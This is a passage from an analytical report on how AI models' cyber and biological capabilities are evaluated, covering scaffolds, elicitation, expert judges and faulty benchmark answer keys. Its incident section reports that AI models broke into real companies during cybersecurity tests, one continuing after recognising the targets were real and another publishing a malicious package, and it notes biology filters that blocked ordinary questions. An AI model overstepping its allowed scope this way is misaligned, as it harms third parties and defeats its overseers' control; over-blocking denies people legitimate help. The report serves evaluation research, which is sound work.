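- if the participant only confirmed that it existed, complexity = detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploitation difficulty.

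If a critical flaw rates 5 for detection and 5 for exploitation, a tester who exploits it earns 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 points, and one who only confirms it earns 5 − 1 + 8 = 12. The formula rewards skill more than an ordinary penetration test does, since clients usually want easily exploited flaws fixed first.

| Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
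| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues designed both the scaffold and the scoring, but the result doesn't seem to depend much on the scoring formula, because that version also came second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The result may depend more on who took part, since the winning professional had done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving the virtual computer.

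GPT-5 appears three times in the table, with scores from 19.4 to 53.2, and only the scaffold changed. The difference nearly disappeared on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. An evaluator who used only those challenges would have missed how much the scaffold matters on a large network.

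The professionals' results also varied widely, from 3 to 13 valid findings each, and most of the flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. Their success was unrelated to how long they spent actively typing. An evaluator who hires one or two penetration testers to set a human baseline could easily get a misleading one.

Agents and people missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS handled such interfaces badly. ARTEMIS got into an older server that every professional gave up on because their web browsers would not open its login page. It could also pursue several leads at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

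Lin and colleagues put ARTEMIS at $18 an hour and a professional at $60, but the $18 version scored 53.2, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $60 is based on the average American penetration tester's salary, while the study's own participants could earn $200 an hour. The agents' figures also leave out supervision by a researcher, who watched every run, and a member of the university's IT staff, who monitored the network.

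The study has limits that its design made hard to avoid. Ten hours is much shorter than a normal engagement. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. The sample was too small for statistical tests. Lin and colleagues received part of their funding from an unrestricted OpenAI gift. The agents ran on 2025 models, so their scores are out of date, but the method still works for newer models.

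It was also a cheap source of material, as the professionals found 49 different flaws for $20,000 in fees, or about $400 each. But these were weaknesses in one university's systems, not unpublished flaws in software that many organisations use. The university fixed them all before publication, so no other evaluator can reuse them.

### Reviewing what an agent did

Evaluators can tell from a flag that a model succeeded, but they need the log, the full record of its commands and reasoning, to learn how it succeeded or where it got stuck. Ghanem described using software to summarise the logs of hundreds or thousands of runs. The logs also show what an attack by an AI agent looks like to a defender.

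Specialists can then work on the point where the agent failed. In what AISI calls task-based probing, a specialist gives an agent a hard challenge and offers hints between its steps to see how much help it needs. Lin and colleagues did something similar with four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS five levels of hint, from a detailed description down to the name of the machine. It found all four flaws at least once, which suggests that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look.

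AISI's specialists also spend time with each new model without a fixed task. One approach is to play an unsophisticated attacker, ask the model how to achieve some harmful effect, and press for detail wherever the answers are worrying. Ghanem said this gives them only an impression, which they then have to use to justify a more rigorous test.

Reading logs carefully takes far more time than evaluators have. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Ordinary security monitoring helps little because it raises an alarm at nearly everything an agent does in a hacking test. An agent that has left the test and is attacking somebody else can look much the same as one doing what it should.

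### When the target turned out to be real

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests involving Irregular. Anthropic was the first, on July 30. On July 21 OpenAI had reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that OpenAI ran itself. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. By July 24 it had found six in which Claude entered the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

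The earliest runs dated from April, and all six took place in or through Irregular's test environments:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the systems as real, but it carried on.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model had considered that this might be the real internet and then talked itself out of it.
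- In one run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor, and wrote that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

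Irregular's explanation focuses on the matching name. Its engineers had checked that the fictional company did not exist but missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the correct addresses inside the simulation, and the models kept to them in the great majority of runs. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with that. Irregular also says the issue came from a single scenario, but Anthropic describes three.

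Meta disclosed its case on August 5, according to CTV News, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given one of Meta's models internet access. The model exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta learned of this from Irregular and promised a full retrospective. Meta later said the incident involved neither an escape from a sealed test environment nor a sophisticated attack.

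Google's incidents took place in May but became public only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Irregular had told Google about them in late July. Gemini entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details it found in public repositories, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google said it had informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but did not name the companies or the version of Gemini.

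Google argued that it had not needed to disclose the incidents, because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the systems belonged to a real company. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The comparison is weak, because a company with a bug bounty has invited people to look. Anthropic judged similar behaviour more harshly, and wrote that even its research model had gone further before stopping than Anthropic would want.

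The victims in these accounts may overlap. Irregular says the scenario with the matching name affected several of its customers, and that different models attacked the same domain. Unlike a developer that builds its own test, a contractor that reuses a scenario can repeat one mistake with every customer's model.

The contract also split the knowledge needed to prevent the mistake between two companies. Anthropic wrote the instructions, Irregular ran the network, and each was wrong about what the other had done. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the company thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the intrusions. Penetration testers settle the scope before starting work. In the Stanford study, every participant had a written scope, and researchers could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine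 or cutting its connection. They ran few enough agents to watch each one, which isn't possible with thousands of runs in three days.

Irregular disabled the scenario, reviewed its logs and arranged for people to review more of the models' activity. It set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree each test's set-up with customers in more detail, recheck fictional names before every run and publish a white paper on good practice. Anthropic said it would monitor test logs continuously and check its contractors more rigorously, and it was arranging for METR to review the incidents. Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

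Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with Irregular in August. It also cited CNBC, which described Irregular as one of the few organisations, along with METR and Apollo Research, able to run advanced cyber tests of AI models.

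## What is missed when the expert does not know machine learning?

A virologist who tests a model by typing questions into a chat window learns what it does for someone who knows a great deal about viruses and an ordinary amount about language models. The model may be able to do much more, and evaluators call this difference the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with an explanation of how the testers elicited those abilities.

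The chat-window result is still useful because many people who might misuse a model would use it the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* similarly treats results from small computing budgets as indicating what poorly resourced people could do with a model, and results from large budgets as indicating what well-resourced people could do. The danger is that a developer mistakes a chat-window or small-budget result for the limit of what the model can do.

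### How much better elicitation adds

The gains are best documented in cybersecurity. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, 2025) collects earlier cases in which follow-up work found far more ability than the first test had. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small amount of computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happens when evaluators raise the limit on tokens.

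| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's test of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw | Google's Project Zero modified the agent | 5% to 100% |
| InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges, with GPT-4o | Five weeks of elicitation | 40% to 92% |
| InterCode-CTF | Eight hours of computing on an H100, a chip used for AI | More than 40% better than the baseline |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks, strongest models | Token limit raised from 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon of about 2 hours to about 14 |
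| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level academic questions | Token limit raised from 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points higher |
| HealthBench, medical conversations marked against physicians' criteria | Token limit raised from 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points higher |

The gap also seems to be growing. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a small, fixed test understates the newest models' abilities most. No model completed AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, far more than a few questions in a chat window would use.

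In March 2025, Palisade tried getting outsiders to do the elicitation by opening a capture-the-flag competition to AI agents and human teams, with $7,500 in prizes. Earlier tests of its own agent had led it to expect AI to solve about half of the 20 challenges it chose, but four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four had taken about 500 hours of developers' time, and another had taken one person 17 hours. A third was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, with instructions for this kind of challenge. The challenges were too easy to show whether the extra hours helped.

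The two agents did differ in a harder competition later that month, where the 500-hour scaffold solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's version of Claude Code solved 5. Petrov and Volkov attribute the poor result to their own scaffold, because they had not designed it to interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. A tester who didn't know that could easily have taken 5 out of 62 as a measure of the model's ability. The two agents may have run on different models, though, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

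Other experiments have found little benefit from a more sophisticated scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding agents with the plainer scaffolds METR normally uses. When METR recalculated the results from many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of them with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

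*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. Outside evaluators who work under a usage cap will reach it much sooner with a wasteful scaffold.

These results are consistent if most of the gain comes from replacing a bad scaffold or a tiny budget with an adequate one, and further refinement adds little. METR's scaffolds were already competent. A biologist with a chat window and 20 hours starts from a much worse position, and so has more to gain from an engineer's help.

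Even a good scaffold doesn't suit every model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs many of them under more than one scaffold. Scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after allowing for cost and for differences between the tests. On one test, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and harmed others. The data cover few scaffolds, and some specialised ones may suit only the test they were written for. In METR's preliminary results, too, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in one scaffold and GPT-5 in another. Somebody therefore has to try several set-ups with each new model, and a hired virologist is unlikely to know how.

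None of these experiments tested biological misuse. The nearest evidence is from Scale AI's study, in which models working alone often outscored the novices using them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same biological test run first by biologists alone and then by biologists with machine-learning engineers.

### Ten attempts, and someone to recognise the right one

Trying again is the simplest form of elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds in 15% of single attempts. It fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.85^10, about 20%, so it succeeds at least once with probability

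1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%.

An expert who asks once will probably see a failure and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a judge reads the ten answers in order and uses the first one that looks right. The table shows how often that answer is right for judges of different skill, using error rates invented for illustration.

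| Who picks the answer | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Chance of ending up with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone choosing at random | – | – | 15% |
| A weak judge | 90% | 30% | 34% |
| A good judge | 90% | 5% | 65% |
| An automatic check that makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Wrong answers outnumber right ones by nearly six to one, so most of the answers the weak judge accepts are wrong and she gains little.

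In cybersecurity, a computer can usually check whether an answer works, so anyone who can write a script to run the model ten times gets the full benefit of the extra attempts. In biology, a person usually has to judge the answers. An attacker who can't do this would have to try them in a laboratory, where each failed attempt could take weeks. The number of attempts a biological test should allow therefore depends on how much the imagined attacker knows.

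AISI researchers measured how much it helps models to know which answers are right by letting them submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. Models that were told after each submission whether it was correct gained 25.2 points over their first answers, compared with 9.3 points for models that received only an acknowledgement.

Even the 9.3 is generous, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, including one the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most tests, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some tests.

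AISI expects extra computing to help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, as it is in most biological work. Raising the computing budget may therefore reveal less in biology than it has in cybersecurity, unless a biologist supplies the feedback.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model might average 15% because it always solves 15% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case ten attempts would be no better than one. Evaluators can check this by running each task several times. AISI's researchers ran each task five times under each condition and counted it as solvable by a model only if at least two runs succeeded.

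### Mistaking fluent text for help

Machine-learning engineers without domain knowledge can make the opposite mistake and overrate a model's answers. Language models write confident-sounding, well-organised text whether or not the method it describes would work. An engineer might see only detailed plans in the protocols that people wrote with Claude Mythos Preview's help, in which the graders found critical failures. An engineer who has never worked in a laboratory could be as overconfident as the novices in the Scale study, though engineers may be more suspicious of models.

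This mistake makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which can lead to unnecessary safeguards that do harm of their own. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with biology filters that blocked many ordinary questions, and that an update in August 2026 cut the false blocks by about 85%. The filters' faults don't show that anyone misjudged the model's abilities, but they do show how excess caution can hinder legitimate researchers. An engineer can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an unusual answer that a specialist would recognise as workable.

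The problem gets harder as models improve because, as Ahmad and colleagues predicted, judging a stronger model's answers takes more knowledge. They report that OpenAI asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. The prediction applies to specialists as well as engineers. Models now outscore the average virologist on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, so a single virologist may no longer be able to tell whether an unfamiliar answer is right.

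### Pairing the expert with an engineer

The most obvious remedy is for the expert and the engineer to work together. The expert identifies the step where a model's help would matter, and the engineer gives the model suitable tools and runs many attempts. The expert then explains what is wrong with the most promising answers, and the engineer uses the explanation to improve the next round. This makes the expert the judge in the calculation above, which uses up her time quickly. If a protocol takes half an hour to assess, ten attempts at one task take five hours, a quarter of the 20 hours that each biologist spent testing GPT-5 for OpenAI.

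The engineers wouldn't cost much compared with the rest of the testing. In 2024, METR offered research scientists at most $365,000 a year, or about $175 an hour. At that rate, having an engineer present for all 380 hours that OpenAI's 19 biologists worked would have added about $67,000, and one engineer could probably help several biologists at once. It is harder to find engineers who are free during the short period before a release, when everyone else at the evaluator needs them too.

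There is little evidence that pairing domain experts with people who know machine learning works. Ahmad and colleagues recommend that internal teams test a model early to guide outside experts on where to look, but they don't measure the effect. RAND encouraged mixed teams in its 2024 exercise, but the highest-scoring team had little biology experience, and RAND judged it under different conditions.

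Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or closely with red teaming. In reviewing earlier research, they note that manual red teaming needs both domain knowledge and an understanding of how to probe models, and that few studies have examined how domain experts and AI red-teamers work together. They also cite research on AI development in which domain experts often ended up collecting data, with little say in how the system worked. Pairing an expert with an engineer could go the same way if the engineer designs the test and the expert only fills in forms, and the test might then draw out the model's abilities very well but on the wrong step.

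A simple trial would help show what experts miss when they do not know machine learning. An evaluator could randomly assign biologists to work on the same model either alone or with an engineer, then have other biologists grade the results without knowing which group produced them. There seems to be no published trial of this kind.

### A specialist on the staff

OpenAI has also advertised for an in-house *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to direct outside experts. The specialist would write evaluation questions and success criteria, choose the outside experts, and review their findings. They would also run the company's "bio bounty", which pays vetted outsiders who find ways round its biological safeguards, and make the final judgement of biological risk before OpenAI paid an award. Hindustan Times reports that the bounty is $50,000.

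In its advertisement, OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. For machine learning, it asks for "enough technical fluency" to work with data, engineering and safety teams, and lists experience of AI safety evaluations as "nice to have". OpenAI therefore wants a domain expert who can talk to engineers, and such people are much easier to find than experts in both fields.

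The salary range is $158,400 to $320,000, plus equity. At $100 an hour, the same money would buy about 1,600 to 3,200 hours of outside experts' time, or four to eight times what the 19 biologists spent on GPT-5. In return, the company gets a specialist who remembers what earlier models did and can make sure that one campaign's findings are used in the next. The specialist can also warn outside experts that a refusal or a clumsy answer may not show what the model can do.

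But this arrangement doesn't improve elicitation by itself. If the specialist relies on engineers to build the scaffold and the engineers are busy, the outside experts will still be using whatever interface the company gives them. One person also can't cover every branch of biology, chemistry and nuclear science. OpenAI has not published evidence on whether campaigns find more with such a specialist.

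### Andrew White and GPT-4

Some hired experts know both their own field and machine learning. Andrew White, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, is a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester. Murgia describes him as a computational chemist with an interest in AI and drug design. White used the model to propose a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He also connected it to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and the system found a place that could make the compound.

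White connected the sources and judged whether the proposed compound made sense. An engineer could have done only the first, and a chemist without White's technical skill could only have asked for a compound and judged the answer. White did this work as a part-time contractor in a campaign where nobody spent more than 40 hours. He was also testing something close to ChatGPT plug-ins, which OpenAI launched only after GPT-4's release. According to Murgia, the testers' findings allowed OpenAI to make sure such results would not appear when the public got the model.

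White's case shows that the contract isn't the obstacle, since someone with both skills can do valuable work in a short engagement. It doesn't show how much the tools added, because Murgia reports no comparison with GPT-4 on its own. Nobody made the compound, so the finding depends on White's judgement of it.

OpenAI later recruited some biologists to test GPT-5 for their experience attacking models and others for their experience in computational biology. Comparing the jailbreaks each group reported would be an easy way to learn which background matters more.

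### Letting an AI agent do the engineering

AI agents now write software well enough that a biologist might ask one to build the scaffold. Some of the evidence is encouraging. Palisade's ready-made version of Claude Code solved as many of the easier challenges as a scaffold that took 500 hours to build. Wei and colleagues found that their cyber agent could improve by more than 40% without outside help, though in that field a computer can check each attempt.

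Knowing when the scaffold is broken is harder. Claude Code scored 5 out of 62 with a scaffold that ran but didn't suit most of the challenges. When METR compared its scaffolds, its researcher read the records of runs where the commercial agents had done surprisingly badly. The scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR also used a language model to look for cheating and then checked the flagged runs by hand. A biologist who relied on an agent for all of this would need to question a low score and know where to look for the cause.

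A developer's safeguards might also stop an agent from building a scaffold for a dangerous test, unless the developer gave the tester a version without them. Testers may have less need for an engineer if future models make their own tools as they work. Gundlach and colleagues consider that possibility but expect scaffolds to stay as important as they are now or become more so. No published study appears to have tested whether domain experts using coding agents can elicit a model's capabilities as well as a professional team can, in biology or in cybersecurity.

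### Permanent teams

A permanent team can put all of this together and keep it. METR could compare the scaffolds quickly because it had already measured both models in its own scaffolds, with the same tasks and software. Someone hired for two weeks would have had to build all that first. In AISI's mixed chemical and biological team, the biologists can rely on colleagues for the scaffolding.

Such teams are expensive and have to compete for staff with the developers they test. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led Scale AI's study of novices, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Governments are spending more in response. Britain announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. In Bloomberg's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the headline should say pounds),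 Reid (2026) calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

The same announcement created the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will bring AI and biology specialists together and have enough autonomy to work as fast as a company. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Biologists at the lab should therefore have the engineers and large budgets that hired experts usually lack.

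But the lab may not use them to test models for danger. In November 2026 Hindustan Times reported that the lab's second objective was to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The Cabinet Office is less specific, saying that the lab's research will strengthen resilience to biological risks, including those that AI makes possible. The lab's first projects are earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement doesn't mention evaluating models, which remains AISI's job. In the short term, the lab could make it harder for AISI to recruit, since both want people who understand biology and AI.

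## How reliable is the experts' work, and how is it checked?

If a test's answer key is wrong, its results are unreliable even when elicitation is good. Since 2025, auditors have rechecked several well-known tests that experts wrote or approved, and every audit found faults in a large share of the questions. These tests cover mathematics, software engineering and academic knowledge, not dangerous capabilities, but their makers relied on specialists and second reviewers, as the makers of biological and cyber tests do.

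### Errors in expert-written tests

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Epoch AI, which runs it, had second reviewers check a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

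The first reviewers probably missed so much because checking these problems takes so long. A typical one takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the writer's solution instead of solving the problem independently can easily make the same mistake.

OpenAI audited two tests of programming ability in 2026. The tasks in both come from past changes to open-source software, and the checks that decide whether a solution passes come from the same projects, so the hired engineers only reviewed them. For the first test, SWE-bench Verified, three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI had kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.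 At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, most often checks that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that a model often failed. Even if the other 362 were all sound, 16% of the set would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Of those, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the set was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one user's audit of the full set, which put the unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's estimate is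 higher partly because it also counted tasks with checks so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, its two counts fall to between 23% and 25% of the set.

Humanity's Last Exam comes closest to the subjects biological testers care about. Subject experts around the world developed its 2,500 questions, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published literature, and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts had spent only a few minutes on each question and that nobody had required a full accuracy check.

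In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The repairs fixed ambiguous wording and missing information as well as wrong answers, so these figures don't mean that most of the answers were wrong.

Hard tests may collect errors when their makers keep only the questions that a current model gets wrong. For example, writers might submit 100 questions, 10 of them with wrong answers in the key. If the model can answer 70% of the 90 sound questions, 27 of those remain. All 10 faulty ones also remain, because the model's correct answers don't match the key. The finished test has 37 questions, and 27% of them are faulty, compared with 10% of the submissions.

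Some evidence suggests the same problem in tests closer to dangerous capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites the researcher Lennart Justen's observation that models' scores on several biology tests had levelled off well below 100%, which he took as a sign of errors in the tests. One of the tests was the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Errors in a private bioweapons test could easily last longer than those in a public one, because fewer outsiders can read the questions and nobody has to publish an audit.

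### What a faulty answer key does to a verdict

Consider a developer that will add safeguards if a model scores 80% on a test. The model is truly right 90% of the time, but 20% of the answer key is wrong. If the model's errors never happen to match the faulty answers, its score is

0.90 × 0.80 = 72%.

The developer would conclude that the model is below the threshold when the model is well above it. With this answer key, only a model that made no mistakes could reach 80%.

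| Model's true accuracy | Score with 20% of the key wrong | Share of the questions marked wrong that have a faulty key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 56% | 45% |
| 90% | 72% | 71% |

The last column shows that as models improve, fewer of their apparent mistakes are real. This is why auditors find so many faults among the questions that strong models fail. It also suggests that auditors could check a test more quickly by starting with the questions that the best models get wrong.

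A faulty answer key does the most harm when a developer uses a low score to rule out a danger. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting, in which a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A model that actually answered 70% of the questions correctly would score 56% with the faulty key, and the developer would wrongly rule out the ability.

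Comparisons with people are more reliable, because the model and the people are marked with the same answer key. An expert who is truly right 60% of the time would score 48%, still well behind the model's 72%, though the gap would shrink from 30 points to 24. The comparison is no longer reliable if the experts share the question writer's misconception, because they would then gain marks for the same wrong answers.

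Errors in benchmark questions can have a large effect on scores. Zhai and colleagues tested eight leading models on the original and corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. Part of the rise may come from how the reviewers looked for errors. They used several models' answers to find questions where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key, a method more likely to catch keys that mark right answers wrong than keys that reward a common mistake. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which develops its own models.

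Faults in a test can also raise scores. On SWE-bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a quarter of the tasks really rejected every correct solution, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of those tasks by luck or from memory. OpenAI found signs that models had memorized some of the earlier test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's release notes. Similarly, a model could look more dangerous than it is if a biological test had leaked into its training data.

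### When graders disagree

Written protocols and attack plans don't have a single correct answer, so their scores depend on the graders. The usual way to check graders is to have two of them mark the same answers and see how often they agree. But two people who call most answers harmful will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two biologists each read 100 answers from a model and each call 70 of them harmful:

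| | Second grader: harmful | Second grader: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: harmful | 60 | 10 |
| First grader: harmless | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 answers. If each had labelled answers at random at the same rates, they would both have said "harmful" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both "harmless" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so chance alone would give 58% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders achieved:

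κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These two graders agreed on 80 of 100 answers, but their kappa is only about 0.5. If each had called 90 answers harmful and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance, and they wouldn't have agreed on a single harmless answer. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only "80% agreement".

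The developer's rule for settling disagreements affects the result. In the table, 60% of the answers count as harmful if both graders must rate them so, and 80% if one is enough. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate minority opinion, while leaving the decision to one senior expert gives that person a lot of influence. When a danger is rare but serious, the dissenter may be the only grader who knows the relevant technique.

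The closest measurement of how well experts agree in practice is a 2017 study by Shoufan and Damiani, cited by McCaslin and colleagues. It found that agreement among information security experts was especially poor when few of them took part in an assessment, and evaluators often have only a few. In biosecurity, the RAND judges' scores dropped after their two-day meeting, which is indirect evidence of how well experts agree.

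Programming should be easier to judge because reviewers can run the code. But when OpenAI's engineers and its software agents reviewed the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, the engineers' judgements overlapped in only 74% of cases with the fault categories the agents had flagged. This is agreement between people and software about what was wrong with a task, so it is only a rough guide to how well two biologists would agree about danger.

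### How dangerous was the answer?

Experts can agree on what a model wrote but disagree about how much it matters. In April 2026 the New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had given scientists information related to biological weapons (the article also appeared in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*).

Several of the conversations came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He had asked models from three companies about topics such as livestock diseases, toxins and how material spreads through the air, and he thought some of the other answers were too dangerous to share. Esvelt believes companies should block a much wider range of biological information and give access only to approved users. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist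 hired by an AI company to test its model, told the newspaper that the safeguards it added after his work were insufficient.

The companies said that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, and each added its own argument:

- Google said its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's conversations, which came from an earlier model, was publicly available and not harmful. It also said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.
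- OpenAI said that the example from ChatGPT did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".
- Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need in order to act. She added that Anthropic had deliberately set its models to refuse more biological questions than necessary.

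The Times showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans, because experienced attackers find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

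Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Google asked whether the information was already public, Sanderford whether someone could act on it, and Kuhn whether it would help a person who already had the skills. An answer could be public and useless to an amateur but still save an expert several weeks. A single severity score doesn't show how the grader weighed these questions, and two graders may weigh them differently. Separate scores for accuracy, availability and usefulness to people at different skill levels would show where graders disagree.

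The article doesn't give enough evidence to show who was right. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and the companies were judging their own products. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, did not report how all seven experts voted. Nobody appears to have graded the conversations blind alongside ordinary answers or pages from the open internet, which would have tested Google's argument directly.

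### Ways to check the work

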